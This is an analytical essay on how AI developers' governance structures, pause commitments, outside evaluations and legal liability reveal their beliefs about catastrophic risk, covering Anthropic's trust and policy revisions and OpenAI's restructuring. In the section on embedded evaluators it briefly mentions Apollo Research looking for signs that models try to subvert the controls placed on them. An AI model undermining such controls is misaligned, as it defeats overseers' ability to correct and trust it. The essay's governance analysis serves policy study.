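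Anthropic's gift of stock to a Public Benefit Fund is less binding than a gift to an outside organization would be, because Anthropic wholly owns the company receiving the shares. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of Anthropic's shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price. The board can add another 2% each time Anthropic's value rises by half, but doesn't have to. Anthropic has yet to give the money away.

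### OpenAI's nonprofit and November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their profits. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would receive anything above that. The cap would therefore cost someone who invested $10 million nothing unless the stake became worth more than $1 billion, which in 2019 was a distant prospect.

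The board of OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the subsidiary and owed its duty to the mission rather than to investors. No shareholder could outvote the directors or remove them. Altman told an interviewer in June 2023 that the board could fire him and that this was important.

OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, reportedly in part over safety concerns (Fortune, 2026), but he returned within five days because staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had voted to remove him, signed the employees' letter demanding his return.

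Nobody had legally overruled the board. But the staff could leave, and Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power, was willing to hire them. Many employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back, since they were about to sell some of their shares at a company valuation of around $86 billion. The directors had told the public only that Altman had not been consistently candid with them, which gave employees little reason to accept a financial loss.

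A board that feared catastrophe might still have reinstated Altman. Suppose the directors put the chance of catastrophe at 12% with him in charge and 10% without him, but 13% if the staff followed him to Microsoft, where no nonprofit could supervise them. Refusing to reinstate him would then reduce the risk only if there were more than a one-in-three chance that the staff would stay, and about nine in ten had threatened to leave. His reinstatement therefore shows how weak the board's position was, but it doesn't show that the directors were unworried.

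Fortune compares OpenAI's old structure with that of Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, which kept an independent board after Unilever bought it. An expert told the magazine that those directors could "do whatever they wanted" and that Unilever couldn't easily remove them. When Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling in the occupied West Bank, seven US states sold almost $1 billion of Unilever investments. The directors could resist their owner for longer than OpenAI's board did, probably because an ice cream maker's value depends less on whether its staff support the board.

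Anthropic's trust depends on its employees in the same way. If its directors dismissed Amodei, the researchers could follow him to another company. They might not need to threaten to leave if Mowshowitz is right that founders and employees together can overrule the trust by voting. Such a vote could also make the company more cautious, since some employees are openly afraid of what they are building.

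### OpenAI's recapitalization

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. About half of a $40 billion funding round in 2025 depended on OpenAI restructuring by the end of the year. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in those states, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control.

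OpenAI completed the change on October 28, 2025. It removed the profit cap and gave investors ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%. The foundation would receive more shares if the company's value rose more than tenfold over 15 years. It can appoint and remove all of OpenAI Group's directors, whatever share of the company it owns.

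The attorneys general also obtained several conditions:

- On safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, and not the stockholders' financial interests.
- A safety and security committee of the foundation can require OpenAI to take precautions, including halting the release of a model, and its chair can't sit on OpenAI Group's board.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors had to be people who weren't also directors of OpenAI Group.
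- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

The first condition is much stricter than the usual rule for public benefit corporations, which lets directors weigh profit against safety. The attorneys general don't profit when OpenAI releases a model, so they are also better placed to enforce this condition than Anthropic's stockholders are to enforce the trust. But the two boards were almost identical at first, so the foundation's directors were mostly supervising themselves.

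OpenAI accepted these conditions because it needed the attorneys general not to oppose the restructuring. With that much funding at stake, a company that wasn't worried about catastrophic risk would have accepted them too. The conditions may well make OpenAI safer, but because they reflect what the attorneys general wanted, they don't show what OpenAI's leaders feared.

| Arrangement | Who can change it | Who can enforce it | What founders or executives lose if someone uses it |
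|---|---|---|---|
| **Public benefit status** | The board and a majority of votes, by default | Stockholders with 2% or $2 million of shares | Little, because directors decide how to weigh the interests |
| **Anthropic's trust** | Founders and employees together, according to Mowshowitz | The company and large, long-standing stockholders | Possibly the chief executive's job |
| **Anthropic founders' share** | It lapses when too few founders remain | The founders | Nothing, because it adds to their power |
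| **Founders' equity pledges** | Each founder, unless a contract prevents it | Mostly public opinion | 80% of their shares, but no control |
| **OpenAI's nonprofit in 2023** | Its own board | Its own board | The chief executive's job, for five days |
| **OpenAI Foundation since 2025** | OpenAI, after notice to the attorneys general | The foundation and the attorneys general | A planned release, or the chief executive's job |

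### Adopting a structure and weakening it

Founders usually choose these structures when the company is young and control of it isn't worth much. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion in 2023 and about $1.4 trillion at its 2026 offer price. If its founders valued control at a tenth of the company's worth and saw a 5% chance that the trustees would ever take it, the trust's expected cost was $20 million in 2023 and $7 billion in 2026. An unworried founder might have paid $20 million just to impress recruits, but would need a much larger benefit to justify paying $7 billion.

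If Anthropic's founders could have got rid of its trust, keeping it in 2026 is better evidence of worry than creating it in 2023, and each further year they keep it adds to that evidence. If they couldn't, its survival shows only what they were willing to accept three years earlier, though accepting a trust they couldn't undo was stronger evidence at the time than accepting one they could. Outsiders don't know exactly how hard the trust would be to undo, so they can't be sure which case applies.

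An old structure may also reflect the beliefs of people who have since left. Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit, and Sutskever and Amodei were both senior figures there when it introduced the profit cap. All three have left, so the structure is not good evidence of what OpenAI's leaders believed in 2025.

Weakening a governance structure can reveal more about a company's beliefs than adopting one. Adoption wins praise, so companies have reason to do it whether or not they are worried about catastrophic risk. A company that weakens its structure faces criticism, so it will usually do this only for something it wants more, such as funding. But a worried company might also want the funding, if it thinks that falling behind less careful rivals would be worse than losing some of its own safeguards.

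The safeguards a company gives up first can show outsiders how seriously it takes catastrophic risk. OpenAI's profit cap limited investors' returns but did little to prevent a catastrophe. The nonprofit's control mattered more because it let someone other than the executives stop a release. A company that needed money but was worried about catastrophe would remove the cap and fight to keep the nonprofit in control. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed giving up both, and it kept the nonprofit in charge only after the attorneys general of California and Delaware became involved.

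That is some evidence that its leaders weren't very worried, but it has another possible explanation. The nonprofit's board had fired Altman a year earlier and nearly destroyed the company in doing so. Even if he greatly feared catastrophe, he might have concluded that this board was a poor safeguard, or simply not wanted to be fired again.

Anthropic also faced commercial pressure when it went public, and the trust kept its four board seats. The founders gained votes mostly at investors' expense. Before the sale, one group of investors elected its own director, but the founders' share now determines who fills that seat. Investors still bought $81 billion of stock, so Anthropic didn't have to choose between keeping the trust and raising money. It would face that choice if the trust's directors blocked a major release and the share price collapsed. If founders and employees then voted to overrule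 the trust, outsiders would have good reason to doubt that Anthropic had ever meant to be bound by it.

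## Promises to pause under stated conditions

A developer can also restrict its own future conduct, without giving anyone else power over it, by publishing a pause condition. This is a rule that the developer will stop training or releasing models if they cross a stated threshold before stated safeguards are ready. Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in 2023 and dropped most of it in February 2026.

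A pause condition has four parts. The first is a threshold, defined as a dangerous ability such as helping someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. The second is a test of whether a model has that ability. The third is the set of safeguards such a model needs, which might include filters on questions about pathogens and enough security to stop thieves from copying the weights. The fourth is a commitment to pause if the model has the ability and the safeguards aren't ready.

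### When the promise binds

Suppose a developer that isn't worried about catastrophe reaches the threshold without the safeguards. Pausing would cost it $6 billion. It could instead break the promise and hope nobody notices, or amend it so that it no longer requires a pause. Since the developer sees no benefit in pausing, it chooses whichever option costs least.

| Chance that outsiders notice a breach | Penalty if they notice | Penalty for amending | Cheapest choice |
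|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $20bn | $10bn | Pause, for $6bn |
| 20% | $20bn | $10bn | Break the promise, for $4bn on average |
| 90% | $5bn | $10bn | Break the promise, for $4.5bn on average |
| 90% | $20bn | $1bn | Amend the promise, for $1bn |

A developer that isn't worried about catastrophic risk would keep a promise to pause only if outsiders would probably notice a breach, punish it heavily, and punish an amendment to the promise almost as heavily. A worried developer might pause whether or not these conditions are met, because it expects the pause to prevent something worse.

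Making the promise costs even less, because the developer may never reach the threshold. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), written before he joined Anthropic, defends such promises as a way to prepare for dangerous models without needlessly slowing progress. That is a good argument for the policy, but a promise that will probably never require a pause is a poor signal of the developer's beliefs. If a pause would cost a company $6 billion and the company sees a 5% chance of ever having to pause, the expected cost of an inescapable promise is $300 million. If the company could amend the promise for $1 billion, the expected cost falls to $50 million, which it might pay just to attract recruits. The promise becomes better evidence of the company's beliefs once the threshold is close and the company has to decide whether to keep it.

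### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI.

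The policy was least specific about the most dangerous models. Anthropic later explained that it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but intentionally left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it had built models at the level below.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists eight revisions since 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Some loosened a requirement at about the time Anthropic had to meet it. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and its new policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3 safeguards, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders.

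Anthropic gave sensible reasons for both changes. Rushing tests makes them worse, and it thought people were more likely to misuse its models by getting past the filters than by stealing the weights. But it could make such changes even without good reasons. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust has no veto, though it elects most of the board. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning.

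Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released on February 24, 2026, was a complete rewrite. It turned the strictest safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic mainly blamed a collective action problem, which is in effect the argument against pausing alone. It added that a developer that paused while careless rivals continued would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

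Anthropic also had practical complaints. The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests wasn't enough to show that the risk was high. More powerful models were available by the time longer laboratory studies ended. Some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, a research organization, found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

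Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Weakening the promise this way would have been much harder for outsiders to detect than openly withdrawing it.

However, a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) already let the company lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Version 3.4 omits this exception when it describes the earlier policy as a commitment made regardless of what other developers did. Given the exception, a reckless rival alone would not have required Anthropic to rewrite the policy. The ambiguous thresholds and the unattainable level of security explain the rewrite better, because either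 could have stopped Anthropic under the old rules even if every competitor was careful.

### What remains in Appendix A

Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026. Its Appendix A contains what is left of the promise to delay. The appendix applies mainly to "highly capable" models, meaning models that Anthropic concludes have crossed its threshold for automated AI research. A model would cross that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

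Anthropic would also meet the threshold if it observed or expected AI capabilities improving twice as fast as they otherwise would, plausibly because AI was doing much of the research. A year at that pace would bring two years of normal progress. If effective scale (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) normally grows ninefold in a year, it would instead grow 81-fold.

Once Anthropic has such a model, or will have one imminently, its obligations depend on its rivals:

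| Situation | Must Anthropic delay? |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Yes, until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, has contained the risk | Yes, until it matches their safeguards |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No |
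| Too little evidence to tell | Anthropic uses its best judgment |

The appendix requires no delay in a close race with one careless company, which is the situation Anthropic expects. A rival can also release Anthropic from the second commitment just by being secretive, because Anthropic would then lack strong evidence about that rival.

The first commitment binds Anthropic only while it has a significant lead, and delaying shrinks that lead. Suppose the company is five months ahead and considers anything over two months significant. If its rivals keep working at the same speed, it must wait at most three months, even if it still can't show that the model is safe. This is much weaker than the 2023 promise, which lasted until the safeguards were ready, though it may be a sensible way to use a lead.

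If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic also commits to making a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delaying anything. The appendix adds that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations. Anthropic had clarified in April 2026 that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, but this did not commit it to pausing.

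The appendix soon came close to being tested. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic amended its prospectus on November 10 to say that it had met the automated research threshold, based on its rate of progress and its expectations for future models. A safety report dated the day before said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain. Both statements can be true because the safety report assessed a single model, while the prospectus described a trend.

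Even if Anthropic was about to build a highly capable model, the appendix probably did not require it to delay. Amodei puts the leading American companies only a few months apart, so Anthropic would have had a hard time finding clear evidence that no rival would soon catch up. The six-week training delay that Anthropic announced on November 30 was voluntary.

The policy makes it harder for Anthropic to go ahead largely because rivals would create much the same danger anyway. Both its board and its trust must approve a report that gives this reason, compares Anthropic with its competitors, and describes what it has done to alert the public. If a company says in writing that its industry is imposing a high risk while it sells products that contribute to that risk, customers and plaintiffs can quote the admission against it. An unworried company would have little reason to publish one. But the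 board could amend this rule too, after consulting the trust.

### OpenAI's clause and the Seoul commitments

OpenAI has a similar exception. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules on severe risks, lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company also promised to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

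OpenAI's requirements stay in force until a rival does something dangerous, while most of Anthropic's commitments to delay apply only when it has good evidence that its rivals are far behind or careful. If the evidence is unclear, OpenAI is required to keep its safeguards, while Anthropic can decide for itself whether to delay. OpenAI's promise is stronger as written, but OpenAI, like Anthropic, can amend its framework, and a company eager to release a model may easily convince itself that a rival has changed the risks.

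At a summit on AI safety in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, made a broader promise. They agreed to publish frameworks setting thresholds above which they would consider a model's risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Four more developers joined later.

The Seoul text makes no exception for a company whose rivals are careless, so Anthropic's current policy is hard to reconcile with it. Anthropic could argue that each company sets its own thresholds, and that a risk is tolerable if rivals would create it anyway. If that argument holds, each company can decide how much the Seoul promise restricts it.

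### Noticing a breach

Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had broken a pause condition, because the company runs most of the tests and decides what the results mean. When Anthropic revised its definition of the automated research threshold on July 8, 2026, it said that steady or slowing progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. The cutoff date for the models covered in its August risk report was a week later, and that report put the acceleration of progress at less than a factor of two.

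METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to the private version of that report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner says METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private report's figures. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold. Outsiders have little hope of proving a breach when experts with inside access can't agree on whether one occurred.

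Anthropic narrowed the threshold in July and declared four months later that it had met the narrower version, so the revision doesn't look like an attempt to escape the threshold. But the declaration appeared in the middle of a share prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page two days later.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. A company worried about catastrophic risk has good reason to withhold information that could speed up the race, but a company hiding an embarrassing result could give the same reason.

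Employees are better placed to notice violations. Anthropic lets staff report suspected violations anonymously and has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. Since July, however, it has had to show its unredacted risk reports to only 200 employees, about 4% of a staff of 5,000, instead of everyone with regular clearance. Anthropic wanted to protect sensitive information as it grew, but the change also reduces the number of potential whistleblowers.

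Outsiders can verify little about whether AI companies kept an earlier set of promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the US government from 2023 onward. They broke each commitment into specific criteria and searched public documents for evidence that the company had met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

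A company scored zero in this study if it disclosed nothing that counted, even if it had excellent security that it didn't discuss. The scores therefore reflect both compliance and openness. The White House commitments didn't include a promise to pause, but pause conditions often depend on this kind of security, and for most of these companies outsiders couldn't tell from public documents whether it existed.

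### Punishing a breach

Some breaches are easy for anyone to check online. The companies that signed in Seoul promised to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. METR's survey of these frameworks that year listed only twelve of the 20 signatories, so the other eight had published nothing. The commitments included no penalties, and no government fined the eight or barred them from selling anything.

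Anthropic faced more criticism for amending its promise than most of those eight did for breaking theirs, probably because people had believed it. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Someone who joined Anthropic in 2024 because of its promise to pause can't get those two years back, and Anthropic keeps the work they did. As with OpenAI's pledge of computing power, the company got much of the benefit of its promise long before the promise required it to give anything up.

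Mowshowitz also says that he would normally read the exact wording of such a policy more closely, but that the new one is built around flexibility. If other readers agree, they will trust Anthropic's next promise less, however carefully it is worded. That loss of trust should matter more to a company that is worried about catastrophic risk than to one that isn't, because the worried company may one day need rivals and governments to believe that it will keep its side of an agreement to pause.

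The public criticism peaked with *The MisAnthropic Statement* on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The statement accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The signatories include the Nobel laureate economist Oliver Hart and the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Judea Pearl. A press release from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that also signed, called them a rare coalition (*Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, 2026).

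The word "quietly" is unfair to the February rewrite, which Anthropic announced with a long explanation. It fits the November disclosure in the prospectus better. Presumably, not all the signatories were punishing Anthropic for dropping a promise to pause. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, noted that they included Guillaume Verdon, who is known for promoting faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos.

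Hart's signature is apt because he won his Nobel for work on incomplete contracts. No contract can cover every situation, so much depends on who decides what happens in the situations it leaves out. When a company promises to pause under stated conditions, the company itself makes those decisions.

Anthropic's record share sale went ahead the day after the statement, but it is a poor test of whether criticism hurt the company. Investors had only a day to react to the statement, and many would have decided to buy long before. They had nine months to react to the policy change, but Anthropic's revenue was rising fast for much of that time, so its valuation might have risen more or less if it had kept its promise.

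Investors are also unlikely to punish Anthropic for the change, since they have reason to welcome it. If they had seen a 10% chance that the old promise would one day force a pause costing shareholders $200 billion, dropping it would have been worth $20 billion to them. Safety researchers, recruits, and customers who chose Anthropic for its caution do have a motive to punish it. Several researchers broke with the company that autumn, and Nolan describes the safety community as once its closest ally. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many good candidates turned it down. But in the earlier example, pausing would have been cheaper than amending the promise only if the penalty ran into billions of dollars, and there is no public sign of a loss that large.

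### Less fear, or less hope

Dropping the promise could mean that Anthropic's leaders had become less afraid of catastrophe. They might also have been just as afraid but less hopeful that anyone would follow them if they stopped. Or their beliefs might not have changed, but the company had grown and so had more to lose from a pause.

Anthropic's own account emphasizes its loss of hope in governments more than in rivals. It had expected that no company could reach the highest safety levels alone. It says it hoped that by the time models required those levels, the world would see the danger and governments would help put the safeguards in place. By February 2026 it thought that policy had shifted toward competitiveness and growth, and that safety had made little headway in Washington. That was a fair description of American politics at the time, and a worried company could easily have drawn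 the same conclusion from it.

Appendix A partly supports this account. Anthropic still promised to delay if it was clearly ahead, whereas a company that had stopped caring about the risk could have deleted the promise altogether. That same week, Anthropic was also refusing the Pentagon's terms at the risk of losing a good deal of business, so it was still willing to make sacrifices in general.

The details fit less well with the idea that only Anthropic's view of others had changed. In that case, it could have kept the old requirements and specified when a reckless rival or an absent government would release it from them, much as OpenAI's clause does for rivals. Instead, it left itself free unless the evidence about its rivals was clear. A company that still thought a pause would quite likely be necessary might have been more reluctant to give itself that much freedom. But a fast-growing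 company that disliked legal and reputational risk would want that freedom whatever it believed about catastrophe.

Perhaps 60% of worried developers and 80% of unworried ones would have dropped the promise in Anthropic's position. If so, an observer who started at even odds should lower the probability that the company is worried to about 43%. Nine months later, Anthropic delayed a training run without any rule that clearly required it to, which is stronger evidence about its beliefs. About a month before the delay, Mowshowitz had concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic would not pace the frontier on its own. Fear of being caught breaking a promise can't explain a pause the company never promised, though the commercial and political motives described earlier still might.

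Anthropic could make what remains of its promise more informative by naming the companies it counts as competitors and saying how many months it considers a significant lead. Outsiders could then judge when it ought to wait, but its rivals would also learn how long it was prepared to wait for them.

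## Accepting inspection, liability and regulation

OpenAI resumed frontier training on October 1 and told the public three weeks later. Anthropic decides for itself whether its lead over rivals is significant. Outsiders would have more reason to believe such companies if someone could check their claims and false claims carried a penalty. Accepting inspection is much riskier for an untruthful company than for a truthful one, so a company's willingness to accept it can indicate whether the company is truthful. It doesn't directly show whether the company is worried, because an unworried company that tells the truth has little to fear from an inspector. But inspection makes a claimed pause or transfer of staff harder to fake, and those actions are better evidence of worry.

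### How a penalty makes talk informative

Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009) models a sender that wants to seem a higher type than it is, and loses more the further its claim is from the truth. Most senders still exaggerate, but observers expect this and can, up to a point, infer the truth from the claim.

Suppose a developer gives between 0 and 20% of its compute to safety, with every share equally likely, and nobody would believe a claim above 20%. Each percentage point that outsiders believe it gives is worth $100 million to the developer. The expected penalty for overstating the share is $10 million times the square of the overstatement in percentage points, so overstating by one point costs $10 million and overstating by five points costs $250 million.

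| True share | Claimed share | What outsiders conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 14.7% | 10% |
| 13% | 20% | About 16% |
| 18% | 20% | About 16% |

When a developer's true share is below about 12%, outsiders can work it out despite the exaggeration. The exaggeration approaches five points, the level at which one more point would add as much in penalties as it would earn. Developers with true shares above about 12% all claim 20%, so outsiders can't tell them apart. Doubling the penalty raises this threshold to about 16% and keeps the exaggeration below it under 2.5 points. With no penalty, every developer would claim 20% and outsiders would learn nothing.

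The expected penalty for a false claim depends on the chance of being caught, so an inspector who doubles that chance raises the expected penalty as much as a law that doubles the fine. Outsiders also need a rough idea of the penalty and the reward to know how much to discount a claim.

A company that faces penalties for false statements can still choose which true ones to make. In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the report, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. The public statement was defensible but sounded more certain than the private one. Outsiders know about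 the difference because METR had read both versions and could describe it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, which he called "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments" (quoted in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). Sam Altman and Elon Musk both backed the idea. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Agreeing to evaluators in principle therefore no longer distinguishes one company from another, but the terms of evaluators' access might.

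Anthropic has given six METR staff company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment team. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reports that Anthropic doesn't pay METR for the work, and that METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports that the company can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

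METR's heavily redacted November assessment of Anthropic's research had looser terms. METR disclosed that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it. Redactions had mattered much less in the spring, when METR examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it notes. Information about the speed of AI research is more useful to competitors than most of what METR covered in the spring, so the heavier redaction may reflect the subject more than a new wish for secrecy.

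Anthropic gives compute and training information as its examples of what is too commercially sensitive to publish, and outsiders would need that information to check a pause. METR's staff could probably find out whether Anthropic left its next model untrained in December, and whether the original November date was firm, but they might have to publish their verdict without the schedules or chip records behind it. Outsiders would then be relying on METR's judgment, which is still much better than relying on Anthropic's.

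OpenAI started with stricter terms for outside testers. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduced contracts that required testers to get written approval before publishing anything. The company also treated test results from unreleased models as confidential. A year later, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can still redact confidential information and ask for publication delays, but under Apollo's terms it can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable.

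Each assessor has a limited job. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them or their successors. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

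| Evaluator | Would it notice a false claim about a pause? | Would it notice a false safety staffing share? |
|---|---|---|
| **METR at Anthropic** | Probably | Possibly, though its job is to assess risk |
| **Apollo at OpenAI** | Perhaps, from the training records it receives | Unlikely |
| **METR at OpenAI** | Only if the claim concerned the run it is studying | Unlikely |
| **Transluce at OpenAI** | Unlikely | Unlikely |
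| **Goodfire at OpenAI** | Perhaps, if it was monitoring the run in question | Unlikely |

These are guesses based on the published terms. For instance, METR could see whether the run it is studying has stopped, but not whether OpenAI has moved the chips to another run.

Talking to employees is the easiest way for assessors to learn what is happening inside a company, and OpenAI restricts it. Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. An assessor with access to Slack could quickly notice if engineers who had supposedly moved to safety were still preparing a training run. Apollo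 can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm it. OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's, that it can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally, and that OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access. However, Transluce will list the requests OpenAI refused and give its unredacted findings to the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, which can halt a release.

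**Ending the access.** Gyges argues, and it seems right, that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. But if Anthropic sent METR's staff home during a claimed pause, everyone would notice and doubt the pause. OpenAI would attract less attention by not renewing its inspectors' access, which expires after four months for Apollo and six weeks for Transluce. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, but haven't settled the details.

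Gyges also questions METR's independence. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. The ties are a reason to discount METR's reassurances, but if anything they make its findings more believable when those findings embarrass the companies.

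Inspection is also less risky for a company that chooses its inspectors. A month before METR's access began, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing, Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. There could be innocent reasons, but a company willing to be inspected by anyone would be more convincing than one that chooses its inspectors.

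### Penalties for false statements

The law already punishes some false statements about AI risk, though the penalties vary enormously.

| Law | What it punishes | Largest penalty | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US Securities Act, section 11** | False or misleading statements of important facts in the filing for a share sale | Investors' losses, up to the offer price | People who bought the shares |
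| **US Securities Exchange Act, rule 10b-5** | Deceiving investors knowingly or recklessly | Investors' losses, and up to 20 years in prison for willful violations | Investors and the federal government |
| **California's SB 53** | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it | $1 million per violation | The state's attorney general |
| **EU AI Act** | Giving the European Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information on request | 3% of annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission |

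SB 53 applies most directly to private risk beliefs because it covers public statements about catastrophic risk, though it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Its $1 million fine is tiny for a company like Anthropic, which took in that much about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate. In the earlier example, a developer that faced only a flat $1 million fine would claim 20%.

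The EU fine is large enough to matter, since three percent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 is about $1 billion. But the rule covers only what a company tells the Commission, so a company couldn't be fined under it for exaggerating in an essay or interview.

Securities law can apply to statements of belief as well as statements of fact. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that someone who states an opinion in a share offering's registration statement without holding it has made a false statement. If a company's leaders wrote that they believed the risk of catastrophe was negligible while privately putting it at 20%, investors could sue. They would need to have lost money and to have evidence of the private estimate, such as emails. If Anthropic's shares fell from the $83 offer price to $60 because such a lie came out, buyers of the $81 billion offering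 could claim up to about $22 billion.

The risk-factor sections of prospectuses are poor evidence of a company's real beliefs. Prospectuses are subject to heavy penalties, but these mostly discourage a company from leaving something out. Investors may sue over a danger the company failed to mention, but hardly anyone sues because it mentioned a danger that never materialized. Lawyers therefore include every serious risk they can think of. If 99% of worried AI developers and 95% of unworried ones would warn of a catastrophe, reading the warning should raise an observer's probability that a developer is worried from 50% to only 51%.

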